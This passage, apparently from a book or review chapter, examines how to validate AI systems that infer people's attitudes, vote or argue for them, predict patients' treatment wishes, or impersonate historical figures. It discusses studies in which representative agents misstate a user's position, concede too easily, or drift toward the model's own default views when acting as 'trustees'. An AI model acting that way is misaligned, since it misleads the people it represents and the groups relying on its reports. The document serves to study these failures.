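Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, compared such readings with survey answers from a European Commission consultation on regulating AI. They studied 348 respondents, including companies, public bodies, campaign groups and citizens, who had each written a text and answered survey questions. A language model rated each text from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights, and the importance of AI systems being explainable. Five runs gave nearly identical ratings (agreement above 0.99), but the correlation between these ratings and the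 same respondents' survey answers was only 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability.

Compared with other respondents, business associations expressed more concern in their texts than in the survey (a difference of 1.0 on a standardised scale), and public authorities expressed less (−0.7). Business associations may want regulators to see them as responsible, and public authorities may want to avoid sounding alarmist. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina can't tell whether these motives explain the pattern, because different writing conventions could also produce it.

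The low correlations could arise even if the model read the texts correctly, because it judged whether a text talked about safety risks, whereas the survey asked how concerned the respondent was. Someone can discuss a risk at length without being very worried about it. The survey answers may also differ from what respondents privately thought, since they too went to the Commission. Still, the study shows that a model's readings can be almost perfectly repeatable and yet have almost no relation to what a user wants to know. A company that infers Maria's attitude from her letter has to test that inference separately, ideally on people who have both written publicly and answered a survey.

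### Placing politicians on a scale

Political scientists have long tried to use what politicians say to place them on a scale, such as left to right. Nobody can observe these positions directly, and the scale has no natural unit, so researchers compare their placements with some other measure.

Le Mens and Gallego (2023), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, asked models to rate single tweets or sentences from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right), then averaged the ratings. They placed American senators using 100 tweets from each and compared the results with the senators' votes in Congress. They compared placements of British party manifestos with ratings by political scientists, and placements of European Parliament speeches with ratings by crowd workers. The best models' placements correlated with these benchmarks at above 0.9.

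Each benchmark measures something different. Votes show what a politician did, possibly under party pressure. Expert ratings show how specialists read the text, and crowd ratings show how ordinary readers do. Gara keeps separate scores for what some parties declare and what they do in office, because an average would describe neither. Le Mens and Gallego also warn researchers to revalidate the method for each new use.

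A high correlation may largely reflect party membership. *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues, 2026) used a language model and a database of parliamentary records to estimate the political positions of 225 members of the Swiss parliament. The estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with positions calculated from the members' votes. But their average error was 0.58, while giving each member their party's average position produced an error of 0.30. Although this comparison favours the party average, which the researchers calculated from the same votes, the high correlation still doesn't show that the model can tell members of the same party apart.

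Models may be better at ranking political actors than at placing them on a scale. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) tested seven models against human coding of how much Japanese and South Korean parties emphasised various issues in their manifestos. When asked which of four parties emphasised an issue most, the models were right 58% of the time, while always naming the same party would have scored 22%. When asked to place one party on a four-level scale, they were right 22% of the time, while always giving the lowest level would have scored 38%.

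The models were consistent but wrong. When their separate placements put parties at different levels, the party they placed highest matched the one they named in a direct comparison 86% of the time. Consistency appeared to be only 58% when the researchers searched the models' prose for the answer instead of asking for it on a separate final line. A failed consistency check can therefore result from errors in extracting the answers.

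### When a system should decline to answer

Sometimes the most accurate description of Maria's view is that the evidence doesn't show what it is. This is different from saying that she is neutral or undecided, which is a claim about her and can be wrong, or that a question doesn't apply to her. Gara leaves a blank when a scale doesn't apply to a party, because a zero would place the party at the midpoint of a dispute it has no part in.

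Many simulations don't let the model decline to answer. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), the prompt requires the model to give exactly one answer per question and to pick the best-supported one if it is uncertain. Models also tend to be bad at declining. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that larger models were hardly better at it and that training models to reason made them worse, although that result predates the current generation of models.

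Whether to decline depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a wrong description costs a campaign 10 points, because a canvasser offends a voter, and declining costs 2, because someone has to ring the voter and ask. A correct description costs nothing. If the system is right with probability $p$, answering has an expected cost of $10(1-p)$, which is less than 2 when $p$ is above 80%. In general, it should answer when

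$$p > 1 - \frac{\text{cost of declining}}{\text{cost of a wrong answer}}$$

Suppose the system describes 100 voters and assigns each description a probability of being correct. The probability is 95% for 50 of the voters, 70% for 30 and 40% for 20, and these probabilities are accurate.

| Policy | Expected right | Expected wrong | Declined | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 76.5 | 23.5 | 0 | 235 |
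| Answer only above 80% | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 | 125 |
| Always decline | 0 | 0 | 100 | 200 |

Plain accuracy, which counts a refusal as a mistake, would rank the policy that loses the fewest points well below the one that loses the most. For a newspaper that would lose 100 points by misreporting someone's view, the confidence threshold for answering would be 98%. A system that states its probabilities lets each user apply their own threshold.

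The seven models Attia and Chudziak tested could answer "unknown". Claude Sonnet did so on 54% of placements and DeepSeek-V3 on 4%. Across all placements, Claude ranked sixth in accuracy, with 21% right compared with DeepSeek's 26%. But when it gave an answer, Claude was right 45% of the time, compared with 28% for DeepSeek. Under the campaign's penalties, Claude would lose 358 points per 100 placements and DeepSeek 702. Declining every time would lose only 200, so the campaign should use neither model for this task.

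These calculations need accurate probabilities, and checking those requires some real answers. Without real answers, a researcher can still remove everything relevant to the rent cap from Maria's file and see whether the system becomes less sure. If it reports her view as firmly as before, it was relying on something other than the evidence about her. The researcher can also estimate the confidence threshold a model uses. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) does this by finding the confidence level at which a model is equally likely to answer and to decline. If that level is 50% but should be 80% given the campaign's costs, the system answers too often.

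A system can also score well by answering only about renters who hold the typical renter's opinion and declining to describe those who don't, like Maria. Any report of its accuracy should therefore include how often it declined and for whom.

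## Error when an AI speaks for someone in a decision

An AI that argues or votes for a group member can change what the group decides. It can also misstate that person's position completely without affecting the decision, if the others would have decided the same way whatever it said. An evaluator therefore has to choose whether to measure error in what the AI said or in what the group decided.

### Outcome equivalence

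*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines faithful representation by the group's decision. An agent represents Maria faithfully if the group reaches the same outcome it would have reached had she taken part herself. This standard is called outcome equivalence.

One possible standard is that an agent speaking for Maria must say exactly what she would say. This is too strict because the agent would have to copy her spelling mistakes even if they make no difference to the decision. It is also too lenient because small differences in what the agent says can build up over several rounds of discussion.

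To state their definition formally, let $\pi^*$ be the way the participants really behave and $\tilde{\pi}$ their behaviour when agents replace some or all of them. A decision procedure $\tau$ turns behaviour into an outcome $\omega$, with probabilities $f(\pi,\tau)$, and $Q(\omega)$ lists how much each participant values that outcome. The error is

$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\; \mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim f(\pi^*,\tau)}\,Q(\omega),\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim f(\tilde{\pi},\tau)}\,Q(\omega)\Big)$$

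where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two sets of expected values. The formula compares averages over many possible discussions, so an agent can't pass by being lucky once. It also takes the worst case over a whole class of procedures and valuations, which the evaluator has to choose.

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on discussions from the Habermas Machine project, in which 2,290 people in the UK took part in groups of three to five. Each participant wrote an opinion on a political question, read an AI-written draft of a consensus statement and wrote a critique of it. The AI then revised the statement. The researchers trained language models to take over only the critiques from the participants. The models could read the opinion each participant had written, so they didn't have to guess anyone's position.

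One participant accepted a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model's critique included this reservation, while the smaller trained model's critique contained only agreement with the draft and praise for how well it captured the nuances.

When critiques from the trained models replaced the human ones, the participants' agreement with the final statement, as estimated by another AI model, fell little or not at all. But the test was easy to pass when only one person's critique changed. An AI judge compared the new statements with the originals, and the gap between the weakest model's critiques and the real ones was 13% when the model replaced one participant and 30% when it replaced the whole group. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the Habermas Machine tends to disregard critiques that differ from the rest. If Maria's critique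 is unusual, her agent could write almost anything without affecting the result.

### A wrong argument that changes nothing

Suppose Maria's city asks five residents to divide a housing fund between new flats, repairs, rent subsidies and legal advice. Maria wants to split it 40/30/20/10, but her agent argues for 10/20/30/40. The total variation distance between two budgets is half the sum of the differences between them:

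$$d(x,y) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |x_k - y_k| = \frac{30+10+10+30}{2} = 40$$

The city would have to move 40% of the money to turn one budget into the other. How much the mistake affects the decision depends on the procedure. Suppose the other four residents all want an even split. We can measure the outcome error as the distance between the budget the group would choose with Maria and the one it chooses with her agent.

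| Procedure | Result with Maria | Result with her agent | Outcome error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority's budget wins | 25/25/25/25 | 25/25/25/25 | 0 |
| The group averages all five budgets | 28/26/24/22 | 22/24/26/28 | 8 |
| Maria decides alone | 40/30/20/10 | 10/20/30/40 | 40 |

An evaluator who considers only majority voting with these residents will find no error, but one who includes the case where Maria decides alone will find an error of 40 points. The measured error can therefore depend more on which procedures the evaluator chooses than on anything the agent does.

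Outcome equivalence also becomes easier to satisfy in large groups. Suppose Maria votes yes or no alongside 100 other residents, each equally likely to vote either way. Her vote changes the result only if the others split 50–50, which happens about 8% of the time. An agent that always votes against her wishes would produce the same result as her own vote 92% of the time. If each of the others has a 60% chance of voting yes, the figure rises to 99%.

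Maria's agent seems to have misrepresented her, though harmlessly on this occasion because the majority ignored it. If she cares only about how the city spends the money, she lost nothing. But the other residents now believe she wants to spend most on legal advice, and they may treat her accordingly at the next meeting. The minutes will also record a position she doesn't hold.

Conversely, Maria's agent might state 40/30/20/10 correctly but give in at the first objection, where she would have argued until the others moved towards her. The distance between her budget and the agent's opening position is then zero, but the outcome error is not. An evaluator needs to report both numbers, although outcome error is much harder to measure because nobody can rerun the same meeting with Maria in it.

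### When agents replace many people

If agents replace a whole group, their mistakes may cancel out. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) tested language models that voted in place of residents of Aarau, a Swiss town that let its citizens choose which local projects to fund. The models knew each resident's demographics, political interests and priorities. Their average consistency with individual ballots was only about 6% for the real vote and 28% for a hypothetical one. Yet the winning projects were about 70% consistent with the residents' own choices under two proportional voting rules, which aim to give each group of voters its fair share of the budget.

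Some of that improvement arises because proportional rules tend to fund many cheap projects, which makes it easier for two lists of winners to overlap. Majumdar and colleagues limited the number of winners to correct for this, and the proportional rule they checked still did better than funding the most popular projects. Even so, the ballot cast for a resident could be almost entirely wrong without her being able to tell from the list of winners.

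An AI's mistakes about individuals cancel out only if they point in different directions. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) built agents from the survey records of 498 South Koreans and had them discuss whether to finish two nuclear reactors. A real citizens' panel had considered the same question in 2017, and 59.2% of those who took a side at the end wanted to resume construction. With all six language models, a majority of the agents ended up favoring halting it. The agents had only five facts about each person, such as age and party, and their discussion was much more limited than the panel's three-day session.

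Agents may also agree too easily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 group discussions of a logic puzzle, with one agent for each participant. Each agent started from the answer its participant gave before the discussion. For the 45 discussions in which every human spoke, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the agent groups in the model's ordinary mode and 96% in its reasoning mode.

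When Shao reworded the puzzle so that the model couldn't recognise it, groups in reasoning mode still agreed 99% of the time, and 74% of all these groups agreed on a wrong answer, so finding the right answer doesn't fully explain the agreement. Agents might behave differently on political questions, which have no agreed correct answer. But if Maria is the only one of five residents who opposes a rent cap, an agent that gives way too readily will remove the only dissent from the record.

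### Habermolt

Some AI representatives already act for real users. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website where agents take part in discussions while their users are away. An agent first interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text file called its memory. At intervals the user has chosen, it checks the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it has enough information about the user. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the proposed consensus statements and may add one of its own. A voting rule then combines the agents' rankings to pick the winning statement.

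Users can correct anything their agent has written, including its memory. They can also ask to be interviewed about a topic before the agent writes an opinion on it. This let Low and colleagues compare opinions that agents wrote from memory with those they wrote after an interview.

The researchers measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were by converting each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. A score of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. Average similarity was 0.745 for 766 opinions that agents wrote on their own and 0.649 for 33 opinions that followed a topic interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all of those agents had a substantial memory of their user. Agents with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions.

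This looks like the problem of individuation again, with the model's usual answer replacing the user's. But Low and colleagues caution that diversity is an imperfect proxy for faithful representation. Users who agree should have similar opinions, and an agent could make its opinions more diverse by inventing them. The interview group also had only 33 opinions, from users who had chosen to spend time on the topic and may have held more distinctive views.

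The corrections are even weaker evidence of accuracy. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked. A revision also doesn't show whether the agent made a mistake or the user changed their mind. The agent can use the correction in future discussions, but similar opinions it has already submitted elsewhere stay unchanged.

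Some of what the site records in a user's name doesn't reflect anyone's judgement. When an agent proposes a new statement, the software puts it in the middle of every other agent's ranking, where it stays until that agent next reviews it. If the winner is chosen before Maria's agent has done so, her ranking still counts, even though neither she nor her agent has considered the new statement.

### How much influence an agent should have

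Two agents can state Maria's position equally well but influence the group differently. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) measured this influence in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, a study for Google DeepMind. They ran 5,947 simulated discussions in which five agents, each representing a simulated person, divided a budget between four priorities on a topic such as AI and privacy. They scored an agent's influence as 100 minus the total variation distance between the budget its person wanted and the one the group adopted.

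Agents had more influence when the simulated person told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state the desired percentages. Agents that spoke later in each round also had more influence. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those running on Mistral Large had the least. Telling agents to argue more analytically had no detectable effect on their influence.

In a second experiment, which used only Google's Gemini models, the average group budget was 75.0% similar to what a person wanted if that person's agent had taken part and 68.8% similar if it hadn't, so having an agent in the discussion added about 6 points. Each extra ten words per message added 0.36 points, so going from 5 words to 100 would add about 3.4 points, more than half the gain from taking part. Changing an agent from as cooperative as possible to as uncooperative as possible would add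 about 3 points.

It isn't obvious how much influence Maria's agent should have. Outcome equivalence requires it to have as much as she would have had herself. If she is shy and usually gives way, a forceful agent that wins her a better budget has made an error by this standard, and so has a timid agent that represents someone forceful. Maria might reasonably reply that she wanted an agent because she is bad at meetings. Her neighbours could object that she then gets more than her share by choosing a longer-winded agent or a better model.

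### Why satisfaction does not measure fidelity

Anthis and colleagues also had 746 Americans try three ways of setting a budget. Participants joined a discussion with AI agents directly, had an agent represent them in one, or gave their views to a single AI system that decided alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single system. Participants rated both discussions as fairer than the single system, and the difference in fairness ratings between the two kinds of discussion was too small to distinguish from chance.

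These results are good evidence that people find AI representatives acceptable, but much weaker evidence that the agents represented anyone correctly. Each participant tried the three methods on three different topics, so no participant could compare an agent's result with the result of taking part themselves on the same question.

Participants rated how accurately their agent had represented them, and generally thought it had done well. But people were more satisfied with taking part than with having a representative, and the accuracy ratings explained almost none of this difference. Some complained that they had no control over the discussion, and one felt that their agent "was steamrolled".

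People can also become satisfied by changing their minds. Participants divided the budget before and after each discussion, and their own answers moved by an average of 13.9 points when an agent represented them and 15.4 when they took part directly. Some of this movement may be ordinary inconsistency, because people who divide 100 points twice may not divide them the same way. But if Maria's agent argues for a budget she doesn't want, the group adopts it and she then comes to agree with it, she will report that she is satisfied even though the agent misrepresented her.

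A person may even like a decision that their agent had no part in. In an earlier experiment by the same team, simulated people rated how well a set of rules represented their perspective. On average, they gave 4.65 out of 5 to rules their own agent had helped write, and 3.97 to rules from a discussion in which they had no agent. As with descriptions of individuals, a high rating is hard to interpret without a decoy for comparison.

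### Delegates and trustees

So far the aim has been for the agent to do what Maria would do. An older tradition in politics holds that a good representative should sometimes depart from what the people they represent would do. A delegate votes as the people they represent would vote, while a trustee uses their own judgement about what is best for those people. Edmund Burke defended trustees in a 1774 speech to the voters of Bristol, saying that a representative owes them his judgement and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". James Madison saw a danger in relying on the judgement of those in power, because "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm."

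Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two standards using language models. They had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters and then had four models vote on policies for each of them. As delegates, the models predicted how the voter would vote. As trustees, they estimated how well off the voter would be, from 0 to 100, if the vote was yes and if it was no. In one version they did this for six successive five-year periods, and the researchers combined the estimates for each option:

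$$U(\alpha) = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \alpha^t u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the estimate for period $t$, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The trustee votes for the option with the higher total.

The choice of $\alpha$ can decide the vote. Suppose there are only two periods, and a model estimates that a rent cap would give Maria 70 now and 40 later, and that she would get 50 now and 65 later without one. The cap wins if $70 + 40\alpha > 50 + 65\alpha$, or when $\alpha$ is below 0.8. Two trustees that agree on every consequence for Maria could therefore vote in opposite ways if they use different values of $\alpha$.

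On subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and climate change, trustees that gave weight to the long term mostly moved towards the expert view. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% of the invented voters to nearly 100%. On contested subjects, the trustees moved towards the model's default position, the one it takes when it isn't representing anyone. Agreement with that default rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. The change was greatest for Republican voters, whose votes matched the default 19% of the time with delegates and 62% with trustees. For Democrats, agreement fell slightly, from 92% to 86%.

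Fulay and colleagues conclude that trustees cast better-informed but more biased votes. The evidence that the votes are better informed is weaker than it looks, because the models' default position matched the experts' on every subject with an expert consensus. A trustee would therefore have moved towards the experts whether it weighed the evidence carefully or ignored the voter and voted for its default. To distinguish these two behaviours, researchers would need questions on which the model's default is wrong. The voters were also invented, so nobody could check whether the delegates predicted their votes correctly or whether the trustees served their interests.

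### What each standard counts as an error

Maria opposed the rent cap when the pollster last asked her. Suppose her agent correctly concludes that the cap would leave her better off over the next thirty years.

| | Agent votes against the cap | Agent votes for the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate standard | Correct | Error |
| Trustee standard | Error | Correct |

Whichever way the agent votes, it succeeds by one standard and fails by the other. A more accurate model won't resolve this, because the disagreement is about what the agent is for. The trustee standard also differs from matching Maria's considered view, since she might learn all the facts and still oppose a policy that would benefit her.

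A delegate's errors are easier to detect than a trustee's. Maria can say how she would have voted, and an evaluator can compare her answer with the agent's vote. To show that a trustee was wrong, the evaluator would have to know how her life would have gone under a policy that the city may never adopt. This makes it hard to tell a trustee that serves her long-term interests from one that follows its model's political leanings.

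Outcome equivalence is closer to the delegate standard, but the two can conflict. If Maria would have changed her mind during the meeting, an agent that sticks to her instructions is a loyal delegate but produces the wrong outcome. An agent could try to predict when she would be persuaded, but the evidence that models can do this is poor. In the nuclear reactor experiment, Jang and colleagues got closer to the real result when they told each agent its respondent's original answer. Five of the six models then ended with a majority for resuming construction, mostly because the agents stuck to the side they had been told to take.

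The trustee standard can justify voting against Maria's opinion but not misreporting it. An agent could tell the meeting, "Maria opposes the cap, but I am voting for it because I expect it to benefit her." If it says "Maria supports the cap" instead, it has described her view wrongly under either standard, even if the vote was good for her.

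## People who cannot be asked

Suppose Maria has a severe stroke before anyone has asked whether she would want a ventilator to keep her alive. She can't answer now, and if the doctors withhold the ventilator, she never will, so nobody can check a description of her wishes against her answer or ask her to endorse it. The dead can't answer either, and people often ask AI systems what a historical figure would think of something that didn't exist in that person's lifetime.

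### Substituted judgement

When a patient can't decide about her own treatment, a surrogate, usually a close relative, often decides for her. Under the usual standard, substituted judgement, the surrogate should decide as the patient would if she were able to. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a "Counterfactual question" about what the patient would have decided and a normative claim that the right decision is the one that matches the answer. The main alternative is to decide by the patient's best interests, which makes the surrogate a trustee rather than a delegate.

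Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, pooled 16 studies of how well surrogates answer the counterfactual question. In a typical study, researchers asked a patient to imagine, for example, being in a coma after a stroke, and to say whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stopped. They separately asked her surrogate to predict her answer. Across 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 pairs of answers, surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patient had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not help. (Some individual studies disagree about discussion. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists one with 50 pairs in which it went with 29% higher accuracy.)

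As with digital twins, a predictor can have a high raw accuracy while knowing little about the individual. In a later study of stroke treatment, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates predicted whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug. Across 200 pairs, they were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have been more accurate. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was only 0.18. It was −0.02, or no better than chance, for predictions of whether the patient would join one kind of clinical trial, a question that divided patients more evenly.

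In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz and colleagues went on to compare surrogates with a rule that contains no information about the patient. The rule, which they based on polling data, predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will refuse it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases, which were probably easier than average.

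On this evidence, surrogates who knew the patient were no more accurate overall than a rule that predicts what most Americans want, but the two may have been right about different patients. A daughter who knows that her father wants every possible treatment can correct the rule in his case, while another relative loses the advantage of knowing the patient by projecting her own wishes onto him. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports a study of dementia care which suggests that surrogates' own values influence what they recommend.

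### Patient preference predictors

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea of a general rule into a patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey many people about their characteristics and the treatments they would want, then use the results to estimate what a similar patient would choose. Critics objected that even an accurate guess based on Maria's age and religion would not respect her as an individual, because it would not rest on her own values.

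*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp et al., 2024) proposed the P4, a version meant to meet this objection. The P4 would be a language model fine-tuned on a patient's own emails, posts, questionnaires and medical records, then asked what she would choose. The proposal was theoretical and drew many published replies.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) presents the most basic objection as a dilemma. If Maria once wrote that she would never want to live on a ventilator, her family can read the message and doesn't need the model. The model may also do harm, because fine-tuning removes the message's date, its recipient and any sign that she was joking. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model will fill the gap with what people in its training data tend to say, in a voice that sounds like hers, and her family will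 mistake a guess about people in general for Maria's own view.

The dilemma is strong, but it leaves out cases in between. Maria may have written a hundred messages that each bear slightly on the choice, including some about independence, her faith and an uncle's long illness. No single message settles the matter, but a model might combine them better than a tired relative could, and this can be tested.

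Other objections concern the data. People present a polished version of themselves on social media. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often contain less about the preferences of marginalised patients, so a predictor might serve them worst. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply that critics should compare a personalised patient preference predictor (P4) with the surrogates who decide now, whose accuracy is poor, rather than with perfect accuracy. They also want the P4 to advise surrogates rather than replace them.

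This is a reasonable standard, but one of their comparisons is misleading. They cite the 85% accuracy from the interview study by Park and colleagues and say that similar accuracy in medicine would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% is normalised, whereas the surrogates' 68% is raw. The raw figure in that version of the study was about 69%. The AI and the surrogates answered such different questions that the similar raw figures don't show they are equally good, but they do remove most of the AI's apparent advantage.

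Direct tests have only begun. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues trained three statistical models on survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographics, one used data likely to be in medical records, and one used richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners, and the most accurate was right 70.6% of the time. These were not language models, so the result supports the general idea of a predictor more than the P4. That accuracy is also hard to judge without the modal-answer baseline.

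The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* page reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype based on a language model. The system learns from how people work through medical scenarios, which is much better evidence than their old emails, but they have to take part while they still can.

### From imagined choices to a real patient

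All these tests use people who can answer. Researchers have little alternative, since a patient who could confirm the prediction would not need a predictor. To get from such a test to Maria in intensive care, we need an argument like this:

1. The predictor usually matches competent people's answers about imagined treatments.
2. Those answers match what the same people would want if the situation were real.
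3. The patient resembles the people in the test, and the data about her are as good as theirs.
4. Her wishes did not change between producing the data and losing the ability to decide.
5. What she would have chosen is what the predictor should be trying to match.
6. So the predictor is probably right about this patient.

A survey can establish that a predictor matches people's answers, but everything else in the argument needs separate support.

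Imagined and real choices may differ because it is hard to imagine being seriously ill. Asking patients after they recover doesn't fully solve this problem, since the illness may have changed what they want. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are about to lose the capacity to make decisions. Researchers would compare predictions from older data with what the patients say shortly before losing capacity and, where possible, after they recover. This would be a much better test than a survey of healthy people, though it would still leave out most emergencies.

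The patients who most need a predictor may differ from the people it was tested on. Someone with no relatives, few records and no advance directive (written instructions for future care) is less likely to have answered a long survey about medical preferences. Some tests do not use real patients directly. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* compared GPT-4's predictions with the choices of 50 synthetic patients generated from real cancer patients' answers.

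Wishes also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care were stable, but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of an AI agent for planning future care, one participant said that priorities shift with age and family needs. The same participant preferred a fixed legal document and worried about an agent that kept learning.

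We can estimate how much these gaps matter. Suppose a predictor matches a person's survey answer with probability $p$, and that answer matches what she would really want with probability $q$. For a yes-or-no choice with independent errors, the predictor is right about her real wish with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

The second term covers cases where two mistakes cancel out. With $q = 0.7$, the result is 0.62 for the predictor ($p = 0.8$) and about 0.57 for a surrogate with $p = 0.68$, so the predictor's lead shrinks from 12 points to about 5.

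This partly supports Earp and colleagues' view that comparisons are worthwhile even though nobody can check the final answer. The ranking holds as long as the gap between survey answers and real wishes affects both predictors equally, but it might not. If Maria changed her mind after a friend's death and told only her sister, the sister's prediction will be better than any survey could show. If Maria and her sister haven't spoken for years, a model with Maria's messages from last month may predict her wishes better than her sister would.

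It is also unclear what a predictor should match. A team planning a resuscitation predictor asked on a BMJ blog whether to train it on the instructions in patients' records or on those the patients would have wanted. Hospitals hold data only on the recorded instructions, which may reflect a doctor's decision. Earp and colleagues want a P4 to match a patient's deeper values rather than the choice she would really make. For example, if fear of needles would have made a patient refuse an intravenous drug, they would not withhold the drug for that reason. This target is close to her considered view, but it is hard to validate. If a test participant refuses the drug out of fear and the P4 predicts that she would accept it, the test counts an error even though the P4 did what its designers intended.

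### Composite historical figures

Jacob Thomas, a data scientist, tried to use a language model to help a person with advanced dementia communicate. Nobody had gathered the person's letters or other documents. The result resembled the person closely enough to be painful, but it did not recover what they thought.

Thomas (2026) argues in *The Miranda Hypothesis* that AI versions of historical figures fail in a similar way. The name refers to Lin-Manuel Miranda, who wrote the musical *Hamilton*. When Thomas asked a model to answer as Alexander Hamilton about slavery, it presented him as a consistent abolitionist. The real Hamilton belonged to an anti-slavery society, but he also handled transactions involving enslaved people for relatives and clients. Thomas proposes that the training text contains far more about the popular Hamilton than by the real one, so the model produces a composite that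 matches him at no point in his life. People who rate answers during training may then reward the Hamilton they recognise. Thomas has not tested either part of this explanation.

The clearest sign of a composite is anachronism. Thomas asked a model to answer as the Abraham Lincoln of 1847 and tell him when a president may go to war without Congress. The model defended presidential power in emergencies and added that history had vindicated those who acted to preserve the Union. In 1847 the Civil War was 14 years away, and Lincoln was a congressman about to challenge President Polk's war with Mexico. In a letter of February 1848, he argued that the power to make war belonged with Congress because kings had so often dragged their people into wars while claiming to act for the people's good.

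Training a model only on text from before a certain date would keep out the musical and the Civil War. But Thomas points out that the model would still blend everything earlier writers had said about a person, including what that person's enemies had said.

### Testing a persona against dated documents

Thomas proposes an experiment with four simulated Lincolns, from 1847, 1858, 1860 and 1862–65. Each would answer five questions under three conditions: with only the date, with Lincoln's writings from that time, or with a modern biography. A historian who doesn't know which condition produced an answer would score all 60 answers, giving no credit for sounding like Lincoln. Avoiding anachronism would count for 40% of the score, consistency with the documents for 35% and plausibility in context for 25%.

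Thomas predicts that the date alone will produce the most anachronism and Lincoln's own writings the least. He expects the biography to make Lincoln seem more coherent than he was, since biographers tend to find a clear story in a life that was less clear at the time. He described the plan at a conference in 2026 but reported no results.

Under this design, a model that receives Lincoln's writings can score well on consistency just by paraphrasing them. A harder test would hold some documents back, as researchers do with survey answers. They could give the model everything Lincoln wrote up to the end of 1847, ask it the question about war powers, and compare its answer with his letter of February 1848. This test would still be flawed, because the letter is famous and the model was probably trained on it. Newly discovered letters would be much better, but there are few of them.

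Dates alone can rule out some statements. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) has models sort claims about American presidents into possible and impossible. For example, Lincoln could have taken a train while president, but John Adams could not have used generative AI. However, showing that Lincoln could have held an opinion in 1847 is not evidence that he held it.

If an AI persona's answer contradicts a letter the person wrote in the month being simulated, the answer is wrong about what the person was telling others at the time, though it may still be right about what they privately believed. In 1858, Lincoln told an audience in Charleston, Illinois, that he opposed citizenship for Black Americans. The speech shows his public position that day, but not how much he believed it and how much he said it to win votes.

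What most people believed at the time is even weaker evidence of one person's views. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tests a simulated Charles Darwin on statements that people around 1882 believed and others that they thought false. These statements can show whether a persona fits its period, but they may not match Darwin's own views, because he spent much of his life disagreeing with his contemporaries. *Chronologic* (2026) avoids this problem by testing types, such as "an American fashion writer in the 1870s", instead of named people. It also cautions that surviving texts are a biased sample, and that a model of them may not be a model of their writers' minds.

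The absence of an opinion from the documents is especially hard to interpret. Cassandra Austen burned many of her sister Jane's letters, so Jane may have held opinions that don't appear in the ones that survive.

### Whether "what would she have said?" has an answer

Jane Austen died in 1817, so even an undiscovered letter could not contain her opinion of AI. If a museum visitor asks an Austen persona whether machines should write novels, the persona will probably give a witty reply, but it is unclear what could make that reply right or wrong.

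The visitor's question leaves out what Austen is supposed to know, and her answer could depend on it. She might be at her desk in 1815, listening to a stranger describe the machine for five minutes. She might have had a year in the present to read the machine's novels and meet the people who sell them. Or the visitor might mean a woman with Austen's temperament born in 1990, though it is doubtful that the question would still be about Austen.

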